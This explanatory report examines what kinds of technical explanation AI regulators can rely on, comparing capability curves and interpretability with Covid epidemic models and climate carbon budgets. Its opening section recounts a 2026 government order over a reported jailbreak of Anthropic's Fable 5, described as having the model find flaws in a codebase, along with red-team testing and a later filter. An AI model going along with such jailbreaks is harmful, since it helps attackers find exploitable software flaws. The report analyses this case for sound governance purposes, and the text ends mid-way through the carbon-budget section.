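# What kinds of technical explanation regulators can use to govern AI

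## What a regulator needs from a technical explanation

Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) make decisions about systems that even the engineers who build them don't fully understand. They rely on technical explanations, which describe what a system can do or why it behaves as it does, but leave out most of the detail. Public health officials and climate negotiators have worked this way for decades, and the record of their models is open to study. AI researchers offer two kinds of explanation. Some fit curves that predict what a system will be able to do, for instance from the computing power its developer used to train it. Others, in a field called interpretability, look inside a finished system for the processes that produce its behaviour. Whether either kind can support a rule, an inspection or a licence depends largely on how the regulator intends to use it.

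One such decision came on 12 June 2026, when the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, to cut off all foreign nationals from two new AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials gave no details of their concern in their letter and had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous work. This jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

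Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the trick and reported that the flaws it turned up were minor, already known, and ones that other public models could find. It also said that before launch, its staff, US and British government testers, and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic is an interested party, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, took a similar view. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon and found no risks that other public models did not already pose. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, so this evidence also came from a source close to the company. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions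 on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

Even if all of these accounts were true, they would answer different questions. The demonstration is evidence that someone got past a safeguard. The comparison with other models helps show whether attackers gain anything they didn't already have. The hours of testing suggest that a broad bypass is hard to find, but not that none exists, and Anthropic itself thinks it likely that someone will eventually find one. An official with all three would first have to settle which question the decision depends on.

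### Four tasks

Regulators make emergency decisions, such as blocking a release at short notice. They also write general rules, check whether companies comply with them, and assign responsibility after something goes wrong. An explanation that serves one of these tasks well can be nearly useless for another.

A regulator writing a general rule has to cover systems that do not exist yet. She most needs an explanation that makes accurate predictions across a whole class of systems, based on something companies can measure. The explanation often does not have to identify causes, because a threshold that reliably separates risky systems from harmless ones is useful even if nobody knows why it works. But companies may learn to stay under the threshold without making their systems any safer. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* includes this kind of gaming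 among the risks of revealing how a system makes its decisions.

Inspectors need repeatable checks. Two inspectors given the same system and instructions should reach the same finding, and the company should be able to run the check beforehand and know what result to expect. An analysis that only one research team can carry out doesn't meet that standard, even if it is ingenious and correct.

In an emergency, speed matters most. In March 2020, as Covid infections rose fast in Britain, a team at Imperial College London adapted its influenza simulation to the new virus, and the results helped persuade the government to impose a lockdown. In *Pandemic Modeling, Good and Bad*, Northcott (2022) harshly criticizes the simulation, CovidSim, but grants that the team produced it quickly in a national crisis. An official can use a rough answer in an emergency if she knows which way it is likely to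 be wrong, what harm each kind of mistake would do, and how soon she can revisit the decision.

Assigning responsibility after harm requires a causal explanation of a single event. A court or accident investigator has to know what the system did with a particular input and whether the harm would have happened anyway. A well-tested average over thousands of systems is little help with either question. Mittelstadt points out that nobody can reconstruct an explanation afterwards without the right records, so record-keeping has to start long before the accident. With Fable, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data so that it could study jailbreaks, but an investigator who arrives in the third month may find no records left.

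### Some terms

A *simplified model* is a description of a system that deliberately leaves out most of the detail so that people can reason or calculate with it. A road map is one example. AI researchers also use "model" for the AI system itself, so this report always calls that an "AI model".

Simplified models come in two broad types. A *mechanistic model* represents the causes of an outcome. CovidSim, for example, simulates people infecting one another at home, at school, at work and in the community. A *statistical model* captures a regularity in data without representing what produces it, as when an analyst fits a curve to last month's deaths and extends it into next month.

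Either type can be wrong in its numbers or in its form. *Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the numbers in a model whose form the modeller takes as given, such as the share of infected people who die. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about the form, including which causes belong in the model, such as whether an epidemic model should allow for people who stay at home before anyone tells them to. Varying the numbers does not reveal an error of form. Northcott observes that each application of CovidSim keeps the same structure and changes only the parameter values.

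A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen, and a *projection* is a statement of what would happen if listed assumptions held. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, made a forecast in late March 2020 when he told Parliament that total British deaths would not exceed about 20,000, which was a huge underestimate. His team's report contained projections of infections and pressure on hospitals under several combinations of policy. Since no government adopted any of these combinations exactly, a defender can always reply that the model was never tested. Northcott answers that being untestable would itself be a flaw in a model, and that CovidSim can be roughly tested by looking at the scenarios closest to what governments did.

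*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove right. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Measuring calibration requires a series of comparable cases, which a regulator facing the first AI system of its kind does not have.

The *domain of validity* is the set of stated conditions under which a model's or a report's conclusions are meant to hold. For example, a developer's safety tests might cover an AI model working alone but not the same model connected to other software. OpenAI made roughly this distinction in June 2026, when it released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers. It said that Sol did not cross its own risk threshold, but O'Brien reported that it conceded unforeseen risks might arise if someone combined the model with other tools.

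### Adequacy for a purpose

Every simplified model is false somewhere, so it is more useful to ask whether a model is good enough for a given job than whether it is true. The philosopher Wendy Parker gives a careful account of this approach in *Model Evaluation* (2020). She starts from the worry that when a model's output fits past observations, scientists announce that they have confirmed the model and go on to trust its other results, even though simplifications that are harmless for the first result may ruin the others.

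She defines two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate for a purpose in a particular instance if and only if using it in that instance achieves the purpose. It is adequate in a *context of use* if and only if the purpose is very likely to be achieved across uses of that type. A model can be adequate in the first sense by luck, as when a climate scientist reaches a correct conclusion with a model that would usually have misled her. An official in an emergency cares about the one instance, but learns only afterwards whether the model was adequate in it. Beforehand, the official has to rely on evidence about uses of the same type, which a rule-writer also needs.

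For Parker, a model's context of use includes the user, the method and the surrounding circumstances as well as the thing modelled, and the model has to suit all of them together. Her example is a computer model of storm surge, the rise in sea level as a hurricane approaches the coast. The model is meant to predict whether the water at given places will exceed set danger levels within 48 hours. Its users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, following their usual procedure, with the power on and in a climate like today's. If any of these conditions changes, the model's adequacy has to be reassessed. A very accurate set of equations may still fail as an explanation because its users cannot find the explanatory part among the complications.

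A regulator is seldom the user a modeller had in mind. For example, a developer may fit a curve of AI performance against computing power to decide how large a data centre to build. The developer needs to know average performance and can tolerate an error of a few months. A regulator who uses the same curve to judge when AI models will be able to help a novice attack a power grid cares about one dangerous ability, and an error of a few months could take up all her warning time. Although the curve is as accurate as before, someone has to supply new evidence that it is suitable for her purpose.

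Climate scientists already make this kind of distinction. The conference paper *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they downweighted or excluded some newer climate models when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

Getting the evidence is harder, because nobody wants to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to learn whether a model of drifting radioactive material works. Modellers instead test the model on other materials in other places, and then have to judge how much the differences matter. Parker says that good results from flat test sites may offer only weak support for the model if the reactor stands among hills. Tests of dangerous AI abilities have the same problem, because the testers use stand-ins for the real attack.

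This standard may be so demanding that evaluators can rarely say a model meets it. The philosopher Joel Katzav has raised this problem for long-range climate prediction, and proposes judging climate models on whether they reveal "real possibilities", roughly outcomes that we have no good reason to rule out. Parker accepts the difficulty and treats his proposal as a change of purpose. If the evidence does not show that a model can predict warming to within a given margin, it may still show that the model can identify outcomes worth preparing for. AI regulators can also settle for a weaker claim. It is easier to show that a system might be able to do serious damage than to show that it will be able to do so by March, and the weaker claim may be enough to justify requiring a test, even if it does not justify banning a product.

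### How an AI model is made, and why its code explains so little

The AI model behind a chatbot is a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. A training program feeds the network a passage of text, has it predict the next word or fragment of a word, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. In later stages, people or other programs score the network's answers or its success at whole tasks, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

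Engineers write the training program and choose the data, but they don't write the weights. Someone who reads the code will learn how the arithmetic is arranged, but won't find a line that makes the system refuse to help a burglar or lets it spot a flaw in a web browser. Those behaviors lie somewhere in the weights, which are a list of unlabeled numbers.

Mittelstadt notes that a trained system can be a "black box" either because an observer has no access to its internals or because the internals are known but too complex to interpret. Developers face the second problem, and regulators often face both.

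Interpretability research attempts the second. Ideally, it would supply a mechanistic account that identifies the internal process causing a behaviour, so that an engineer could stop the behaviour by removing the process. Inspectors and courts could use such an account. Many of the methods Mittelstadt surveys instead build a simpler model that mimics the original. When this model explains individual outputs, it is accurate only for a "slice" of the original system's behaviour, and its makers have to trade off its simplicity, the insight it gives and the size of the slice. The problem of the domain of validity therefore applies to the simpler model too.

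A *capability model* is a statistical model that predicts what an AI system can do from computing power, test scores or time, without describing the system's internal workings. It may be useful for writing rules, where prediction matters more than causes, but it offers little to an investigator who has to explain one accident.

### What carries over from pandemics and climate

Pandemics and climate are useful comparisons for AI because governments had to act on simplified models of systems they could not experiment on at full scale, and experts disagreed in public. For pandemics at least, enough time has passed to compare some of the models' numbers with what happened. AI regulators also face some of the same obstacles. Parker's handbook chapter *Model Evaluation* lists limited observations and opaque models among the reasons a model's quality can be hard to judge with confidence.

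Two limits of the comparison matter throughout. AI systems change within months, partly because their makers are trying to change them. Anthropic brought Fable back less than three weeks after the order with a new classifier, a filter meant to block attempts to exploit the model, as Kanchwala reported in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). The product that returned was therefore a little different from the one officials had blocked. The physics of a warming atmosphere will be the same in ten years. Viruses do change, and by December 2020 researchers were measuring how much faster the Alpha variant spread.

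Northcott explains why this matters. An astronomer can predict the path of a newly discovered moon by applying Newton's laws and relying on their success elsewhere, because gravity works the same way everywhere. But if a child is carrying a toy moon on a string around a toy planet, two completed orbits are poor evidence of a third, because the child may stop at any time. Past success carries over to new cases only when the underlying relations are stable. Otherwise, somebody has to investigate each case afresh. Northcott considers epidemics to be like the toy moon. Whether AI is more like the real moon or the toy one is an open question, and the answer may differ from one ability to another.

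The other limit is that the regulated company usually holds the evidence. It builds the model, runs most of the tests and keeps the data, whereas the health agencies that counted deaths in 2020 and the weather services that measure temperature don't sell what they measure. This makes even adequacy for a purpose harder to use as a standard. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extend that standard to data, which they think scientists should also judge by fitness for a particular use. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, replies with a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good way to evaluate data when one group generates them and another uses them. A regulator reading a company's test results is in much the same position as the second group, and the company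 also has a stake in what she concludes.

Governments can also make it harder for outsiders to check AI models. An executive order of June 2026 allowed US officials to vet the most advanced AI systems for up to 30 days before release if developers volunteered. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that the group Protect Democracy went to court for information about it. The administration had also asked American developers not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, before release. It dropped that request by October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s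 testing of AI models* (2026). Such requests matter because a tester who doubts a developer's account of an unreleased model needs the developer to grant access, whereas an epidemiologist abroad who doubted the Imperial projections could build a rival model from published case counts.

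## Epidemic models in pandemic policy

Anyone with a calculator can work through the simplest epidemic model. The simulations that governments consulted in 2020 were far more detailed, but their most alarming numbers came from much the same reasoning, so the simple model is useful for seeing which assumptions mattered.

### The basic model

The susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model puts everyone into one of three groups. Susceptible people can catch the disease, infected people can pass it on, and recovered people can do neither. If S is the susceptible share of the population and I is the infected share, then on each day:

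new infections = β × S × I

recoveries = γ × I

Here β is the number of people one infected person would infect in a day if nobody were immune, and γ is the fraction of infected people who recover in a day. Suppose β is 0.48 and γ is 0.2, so an infection lasts five days on average. In a population with no immunity, each infected person then infects 0.48 × 5 = 2.4 others, a figure called the reproduction number, R.

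As the disease spreads, infected people increasingly meet others who have already had it. With R at 2.4, each case leads to only 1.2 more once half the population is immune. Infections stop rising when R × S falls to 1, which happens when a share 1 − 1/R of the population is no longer susceptible. This share is called the *herd immunity threshold*, and here it is 58%.

The epidemic continues past that point because about 22% of the population is then infected and goes on infecting others, though at a falling rate. The final total can be calculated from one person's chance of escaping infection throughout the epidemic. If a share z of the population eventually catches the disease, a person has on average Rz contacts that would infect them, and the chance of escaping all of them is exp(−Rz). This chance equals the share of people who escape, 1 − z, so z = 1 − exp(−Rz). With R at 2.4, about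 88% of the population is eventually infected.

For Covid, modellers usually added an "exposed" group of people who have caught the virus but can't yet transmit it. That changes the timing of the epidemic but not the 58% or the 88%. Those two figures depend on the assumptions that everyone is equally susceptible, that people mix evenly and don't change their habits, and that immunity lasts.

### When people differ

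If people differ in susceptibility, the most susceptible tend to catch the virus early, and the people who remain are harder to infect. The coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how much susceptibility varies. If susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a standard choice for quantities that can't be negative, the threshold becomes 1 − (1/R)^(1/(1+CV²)).

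When susceptibility has a coefficient of variation (CV) of 1, the most susceptible tenth of the population accounts for about a third of all susceptibility, and the herd immunity threshold drops from 58% to about 35%. By the time 35% of people have had the virus, the other 65% are on average about 65% as susceptible as the population was at the start, so each case infects about one other person (2.4 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 1). The final share infected also falls, from 88% to 58%.

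Both versions have the same R and the same initial growth, so case counts from the first weeks can't show which is right. This uncertainty is structural, because changing R can't turn the first version into the second.

A central criticism in *Limitations of models for guiding policy in the COVID-19 pandemic* (McKeigue and Wood, 2022) is that the modellers advising British ministers in March 2020 treated everyone within an age band as equally susceptible and equally connected. They predicted that an unchecked first wave would infect more than 80% of the population. McKeigue and Wood point out that models without this assumption predict much smaller epidemics, and that in most European countries the first wave infected no more than 10% of people, whatever restrictions the government imposed.

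The second point is weaker than it looks because ten percent is far below even the 35% threshold, so immunity alone is unlikely to have ended those first waves. People had also changed their behaviour, either under orders or before any were issued.

Some researchers in 2020 put the herd immunity threshold as low as 10 or 20%, but later waves cast doubt on those estimates. All four nations of the UK had another large wave in late 2020, according to *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett's statement as chair of the UK's official Covid-19 Inquiry. The virus also changed. A variant that spreads 50% more easily would raise R from 2.4 to 3.6, which lifts the threshold from 58% to 72% in the equal-susceptibility model and from 35% to 47% in the model where susceptibility varies. Immunity also faded, and Omicron infected many people who had already had the virus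 or a vaccine.

None of this refutes the formula, and ignoring differences between people probably did exaggerate the size of an unchecked first wave. But if a government had treated 35% as the end point of the epidemic, it would have been relying on a value of R and on immunity, neither of which lasted.

### Report 9

The Imperial College team published its ninth Covid report on 16 March 2020. According to Northcott, the modellers used real data on ages, household sizes, class sizes, workplaces and commuting distances. They then added properties of the virus, including its incubation period, an R between 2.0 and 2.6, and a fatality rate of up to about 1% of those infected.

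The team had to rely largely on educated guesses about the effects of policy. It assumed, for example, that 70% of households would comply if people with symptoms had to stay at home for seven days, and that doing so would cut those people's contacts outside the household by 75%. It also assumed that half of household members would comply with voluntary quarantine and that most measures would last three months, but Northcott notes that Britain kept several of its rules for almost a year and a half.

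The team compared three options. With no intervention, it projected 510,000 deaths in the UK. Under "mitigation", which would slow the epidemic without stopping its growth, it projected 250,000 deaths at best, with demand for intensive care many times higher than capacity. Under "suppression", the government would bring R below 1 and reimpose restrictions whenever infections climbed, until a vaccine or treatment arrived. The team recommended suppression.

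The largest of these figures can be roughly estimated without a simulation. If 80% of the UK's roughly 67 million people catch a virus that kills just under 1% of those it infects, about half a million die. CovidSim included more detail so that it could compare policies, but much less evidence supported that part of the model.

The figure of 510,000 deaths was a projection that assumed the government did nothing and the public carried on as normal, so it shouldn't be judged as a forecast of the actual death toll. It also wasn't a careful account of what doing nothing would have meant, because it left out two effects. Northcott points out that with hospitals swamped, the fatality rate would probably have risen well above 1%, and at 2% the total would have passed a million. Frightened people also stay at home without being told, which the modellers acknowledged but did not include. These omissions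 bias the figure in opposite directions, and nobody knows how far they offset each other.

Ministers announced voluntary restrictions on the day the report came out and ordered a lockdown a week later. The mitigation figure mattered more to that decision than the 510,000, since few people were proposing to do nothing, but it was fragile. The team wrote that it had reached its conclusion only in the previous few days, when estimates of the demand for intensive care doubled. McKeigue and Wood think the new estimate was too high. The modellers assumed that about 2% of infected people would need critical care. Far fewer entered it in the first wave, although that share also depended on whom doctors chose to admit.

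The team tested whether its recommendation held under different values of R, the fatality rate and the number of cases that would trigger restrictions, but CovidSim has more than 900 parameters. Later work put the original R at about 3, above the range the team had tested, though a higher R would have strengthened the case for suppression. The more serious gap was in the model's structure, which Northcott says omitted the public's responses and the role of "super-spreader" events.

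Northcott goes too far in concluding that the simulation's advice carried no weight as evidence, and that the government was lucky if the lockdown was the right decision. The basic arithmetic was sound enough to show that a new virus with an R above 2 and a fatality rate near 1% could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and an official could reasonably act on that possibility. But Report 9 could not give her a reliable estimate of how much each measure would help or how long it would have to last.

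### A curve and a campus

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, took a very different approach that spring. Its analysts fitted a bell-shaped curve to daily deaths and used places where deaths had already peaked, such as Wuhan, to estimate when they would peak elsewhere. The White House cited the results. In early April 2020 the IHME's central estimate was about 60,000 American deaths by early August, but the official count passed 60,000 before the end of April.

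The model used a bell curve, which falls as quickly as it rises. American deaths fell slowly, because the restrictions in most states were enough to stop the epidemic from growing but not to make it collapse as it had in Wuhan. The model did not include transmission, so it could not represent the difference between a strict lockdown and a loose one. The analysts could adjust the height and date of the peak, but they could not make deaths fall more slowly than they rose.

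Fitting curves to deaths can be a reasonable way to make short-term forecasts. Jit, Ainslie and colleagues explain in *Reflections On Epidemiological Modeling To Inform Policy During The COVID-19 Pandemic* that such forecasts usually assume that quantities such as R will stay the same, which makes them useful for a few weeks. The IHME's curve, however, covered four months.

The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Sergei Maslov made nearly the opposite mistake at the University of Illinois. Their team's model for reopening the campus in autumn 2020 included students studying, eating and partying, and even the number of virus particles someone might emit while shouting in a crowded bar. They allowed for wide uncertainty in many inputs. On their advice, the university tested every student twice a week, required masks and set up contact tracing. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of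 Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic*, nearly 800 students had tested positive by 3 September, one week into the term, which was more than the model had projected by Thanksgiving.

The team's model did not account for students who tested positive, were ordered to quarantine and went to parties anyway. A few such students were enough to make its predictions wrong. Trying a range of values for the other inputs couldn't make up for the omission, because none of those inputs represented infected students who ignored the rules.

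Goldenfeld defended the model by saying it was meant to find out whether a set of measures could work, not to predict the number of cases on a given date. In Parker's terms, the model may have been adequate for the first purpose but not the second. But to decide whether to bring tens of thousands of students back, the university needed to know whether the measures would work with the students it had. The twice-weekly tests at least exposed the error within a week, and administrators suspended nonessential activities across the campus. AI regulators are likely to face similar errors, because users of an AI system can also do things its developer didn't test.

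### The Omicron scenarios

By December 2021 British modellers had almost two years of data and most adults had been vaccinated, so ignorance was less of an excuse for inaccurate projections. On 15 December the modelling group of SAGE, the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, published scenarios for the new Omicron variant. The group projected that deaths in England would peak at between 600 and 6,000 a day if ministers kept the existing light restrictions unchanged. Ministers did so, and deaths peaked at 202 a day, about a third of the lower bound.

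Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell argue in *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* that a projection becomes a forecast once its scenario comes true, and that critics may then judge it as one. They find that the projected range was too wide to plan with and still did not include the actual outcome.

They make a similar complaint about July 2021, when England was about to lift most restrictions. SAGE's range for daily hospital admissions included the actual peak of around 1,000, but it ran from 100 to 10,000, which was too wide to be very informative about the rest of the summer. The modellers were also too confident about the near future. Admissions exceeded their upper bound in the weeks before lifting restrictions could have had any effect, even though the modellers had recent data to work from.

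Jit and colleagues defend scenario models in general and suggest judging them by whether they helped people prepare. An alarming projection may turn out wrong because it persuaded people to be careful. A defender of the Omicron scenarios could add that they depended on how severe the variant was and how cautiously people behaved before Christmas, as well as on the restrictions, and that a projection becomes a forecast only if all of its conditions hold.

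This reply is good, but it does not settle whether the assumptions about severity were reasonable on 15 December. On that question, Streicher and colleagues have the better case. Omicron had already peaked in South Africa, where doctors were reporting milder illness. SAGE noted these early signs, but said it was unknown whether the UK would see the same, given its different population, vaccines and health care.

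Streicher and colleagues show that a rough check could have caught an implausible result in SAGE's projections. Together, the upper bounds for deaths and admissions implied that 60% of Covid patients admitted to hospital would die. In England that rate had fallen from 43% in the first wave to 32% with Alpha and 16% with Delta. A rise to 60% in a largely vaccinated population would have required an extraordinarily dangerous virus, and the actual rate was 10%.

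On 19 December Streicher posted an estimate on Twitter. He took the peak in Gauteng, South Africa's most densely populated province, corrected it for deaths that officials had missed, and got a worst case equivalent to about 295 deaths a day in England. This was much closer to what happened, but it was a single forecast that he later chose to write about, so it is weak evidence of calibration. The stronger evidence is that SAGE relied on two models of the same mechanistic type, and that a few lines of arithmetic with old hospital data would have given reason to doubt their upper range.

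### The Inquiry and the 23,000 deaths

Hallett published her report on political decision-making in November 2025. She praised SAGE for giving high-quality advice very quickly. But she found that ministers had misled the public by repeating that they were "following the science", as though the scientists were making the decisions, and some of those scientists received threats.

Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, also found that the modellers had worked apart from the experts on behaviour. She quotes Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, describing its links with SAGE's behavioural scientists as "non-existent initially". This mattered in practice because the public's response was among the largest omissions from Report 9. Hallett was concerned to learn that the same problem had recurred during the 2022 mpox outbreak.

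One of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's lessons, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), is that decision-makers should have the limitations of data clearly explained to them. The Inquiry did not do this consistently in its own reporting. Its executive summary stated that "modelling has established" that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or approximately 23,000. The main report said more cautiously that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. The even shorter *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* used the phrase "modelling shows".

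The Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson quickly accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact, GB News reported in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The UK's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, partly agreed. Its director general, Ed Humpherson, wrote in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that the word "established" overstated the confidence anyone could have in the figure. He took no position on whether the lockdown came too late.

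Humpherson also questioned the summary's attribution of the 23,000 deaths to the timing of the compulsory lockdown. Neil Ferguson, whose evidence supplied the 48%, confirmed to the watchdog that his team had modelled both the lockdown of 23 March and the voluntary measures of 16 March starting a week earlier.

This greatly affects how the number should be interpreted. While an epidemic is growing, acting a week earlier prevents a week of growth, so if infections double in that week, the simplest model predicts a reduction of about half. But the growth may have stopped before the lockdown. Streicher and colleagues applied a more recent statistical model to London's case data and estimated that R had already fallen below 1 there by 23 March. If they are right, much of the benefit in Ferguson's calculation could have come from starting the voluntary measures sooner, and readers of the summary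 would have drawn the wrong lesson about compulsion.

The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied to the watchdog in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He accepted that "established" was too definitive and promised stronger checks on statistics in future summaries. He conceded less on the second problem, writing that the academic paper behind the estimate had not made its assumption about voluntary measures clear, and that the correction did not change the Inquiry's position because Hallett had relied on all the evidence before her, not on one model. That may be a fair defence of her finding that the government acted too late, but it doesn't justify using the 23,000 figure to measure what the compulsory order alone would have achieved.

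Others rejected the estimate altogether. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cited a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier studies, which found that lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average. But an average over many countries is poor evidence about one week in England. The effect of a lockdown depends on when it starts, what people were already doing and how fast the virus is spreading, so Northcott advises against judging lockdowns by statistical comparisons across countries.

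### One model for everywhere, or one for each case

Northcott blames the failures of 2020 on reliance on a "master model", his name for a single structure reused in every epidemic. He instead recommends a "contextual" strategy, in which researchers keep many modest models, investigate each case to find out which one applies, and trust that model only if it has proved accurate in that case.

His example of success is a study of the Alpha variant in December 2020 by Erik Volz and colleagues at Imperial College, several of whom had worked on Report 9. They wanted to know whether Alpha spread more easily than the older virus, and by how much. They tracked its share of random samples, followed a genetic marker that showed up in routine tests, mapped its spread across England, compared its prevalence with local values of R, and fitted a partly genetic model to the case numbers. All five methods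 gave roughly the same answer, that Alpha added between 0.4 and 0.7 to R.

The team also tested the rival explanation that Alpha had a shorter incubation period, so that each round of infection came sooner. If so, Alpha should have declined *faster* than the old virus wherever infections were falling, and it didn't. Volz and colleagues warned that their estimate applied to a period of strict social distancing, and Alpha's advantage does indeed seem to have changed afterwards.

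The other cases support Northcott's view that the type of model matters less than how people use it. The IHME's model had no mechanism and CovidSim had hundreds of parameters, yet each team applied a single structure everywhere. When Omicron emerged, Streicher looked for the most relevant recent outbreak and adjusted for the differences, whereas SAGE's modellers left the South African evidence out of their projections because of those differences.

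The Illinois case is harder for Northcott. Goldenfeld and Maslov built their model for a single campus and included a lot of local detail, but it failed in a week. Northcott could answer that the contextual strategy requires local *testing* and that detail is no substitute, but nobody could have tested the model on a reopened campus before the campus reopened. The strategy helps an official judge how much to trust a model that has been in use for a while, but it helps less with the first decision.

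Comparing Report 9 with the Alpha study is a little unfair, because Volz and colleagues measured something that was already happening, while Ferguson's team had to predict what would happen under policies that Britain had never tried. Northcott denies that this is the important difference, and argues that experience from China, Italy and earlier epidemics could have supported rough projections in March 2020. Perhaps it could, but the projections would have been very rough, and ministers would still have had to choose a policy.

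Some of the most useful models of the pandemic estimated its current size rather than predicting its long-range course. In January 2020 Joseph Wu's team in Hong Kong used the few cases detected abroad and travel volumes out of Wuhan to work out that the outbreak there was much larger than officials had announced. In March, according to Jit and colleagues, real-time analyses showed that the UK had more than 100,000 cases when it had reported only 6,000. New data could soon show whether such estimates were right. Similarly, if a capability model estimates what today's AI systems can do, a regulator can check it much sooner than a model that predicts what systems will do in three years.

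### Modellers and ministers

Even a good model may not help if nobody in government understands it, or if nobody outside the modelling team can check it. Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *How does policy modelling work in practice?*, interviewed 27 modellers, advisers and officials in 12 countries and Hong Kong about how modelling teams worked with government. They sorted the arrangements into five types by the number of modelling teams, whether the teams worked together and how close they were to government.

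Britain and Kenya had several teams whose results a committee of modellers could compare. South Africa had too few people for that, so its teams divided up the questions and worked as a single group. Peru relied on a single unit inside the government. In South Korea, separate teams sent their reports to officials without discussing them first, and an infectious-disease specialist who was not a modeller had to interpret the results.

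Hadley and colleagues found no best system, although they suspect that the isolated teams in South Korea and Uganda were less effective. Their classification shows which governments could have a result checked. When several teams work on the same question, a mistake by one may be noticed. SAGE's experience with Omicron suggests that the teams also need to use different methods, because similar models can share a mistake. An AI regulator who receives only one developer's predictions about its own system has less protection against mistakes than a government with several teams, even if those teams use similar models.

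In several countries the most senior modeller explained the results to ministers. In Britain, civil servants with modelling experience did much of this work, and they agreed the slide headings with Cabinet Office officials. They wanted a minister who read only the headings to understand the implications.

When Hadley and colleagues asked people about their biggest mistakes, one said that modellers had let politicians claim more certainty than the models supported. Others regretted using worst-case scenarios to justify decisions, relying on a single model, or leaving out social and economic effects. One said they had underestimated the number of deaths. These are personal recollections, usually from only two people per country, and the researchers left out countries that had made little or no use of models, so the study can't show whether modelling improved the response.

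South Africa's consortium learned from its mistakes during the pandemic. Streicher and colleagues report that its early short-term forecasts were inaccurate, and that in the second wave it chose not to publish model-based projections and instead built a set of indicators to track infections. By the third wave it was publishing short-term statistical forecasts alongside longer mechanistic ones, so that each could be checked against the other. When Omicron arrived, the government kept its existing restrictions, which proved to be the right decision. By the time Hadley and colleagues did their interviews, the consortium had failed to find long-term funding and had closed.

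## Climate models in policy: carbon budgets and the social cost of carbon

Climate policy depends on two simplified models with very different records. One relates global warming to the total carbon dioxide (CO2) that people have emitted, and it has held up well enough for governments to base net-zero targets on it. The other puts a price on the damage from each tonne of CO2. US officials set that price at $21 in 2010 and $190 in 2023, and in 2025 they stopped using it.

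### Why warming follows total emissions

The largest climate models divide the air and the ocean into a grid of boxes and calculate how heat, water and carbon move between them. A long simulation can take a supercomputer months. When researchers plot the simulated warming against total emissions, the results fall close to a straight line, even though nobody writes a rule linking the two into the models.

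The slope of the line varies from model to model. In its Sixth Assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, estimated it at 0.45 °C per 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes) of CO2. The IPCC gave at least a two-in-three chance that the slope was between 0.27 and 0.63 °C.

Warming rises nearly in a straight line with total CO2 emissions because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne of CO2 in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, which on its own would make warming level off as emissions add up. But the ocean and the land absorb a smaller share of each extra tonne emitted, so more of it stays in the air.

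The date of an emission matters little for a similar reason. After a power station emits a tonne of CO2, the ocean gradually absorbs some of it, which cools the surface. Over the same decades, the deep ocean warms and draws less heat from the surface, which keeps the surface warmer. The two effects roughly cancel, so a tonne emitted in 1960 and a tonne emitted in 2020 have almost the same effect on temperature.

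Physics explains the line, so it deserves more trust than one that merely fits past data. In its Fifth Assessment, the IPCC said that the relation applies only up to about 2,000 Gt of carbon (roughly 7,300 Gt of CO2) and only until temperatures peak. People have emitted about 2,600 Gt of CO2 since 1850, well below that emissions limit.

If warming depends on the running total of CO2 emissions, it stops only when people add no more CO2 than they remove. This holds whether the slope is 0.3 or 0.6, so it is a solid basis for a long-term target.

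### How much carbon is left

The relation can also turn a temperature limit into a *carbon budget*, the amount of CO2 that people can still emit before they cross the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.2 °C away. Then the budget is

0.2 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 440 Gt

With a slope of 0.63 it would be about 320 Gt, and with a slope of 0.27 about 740 Gt.

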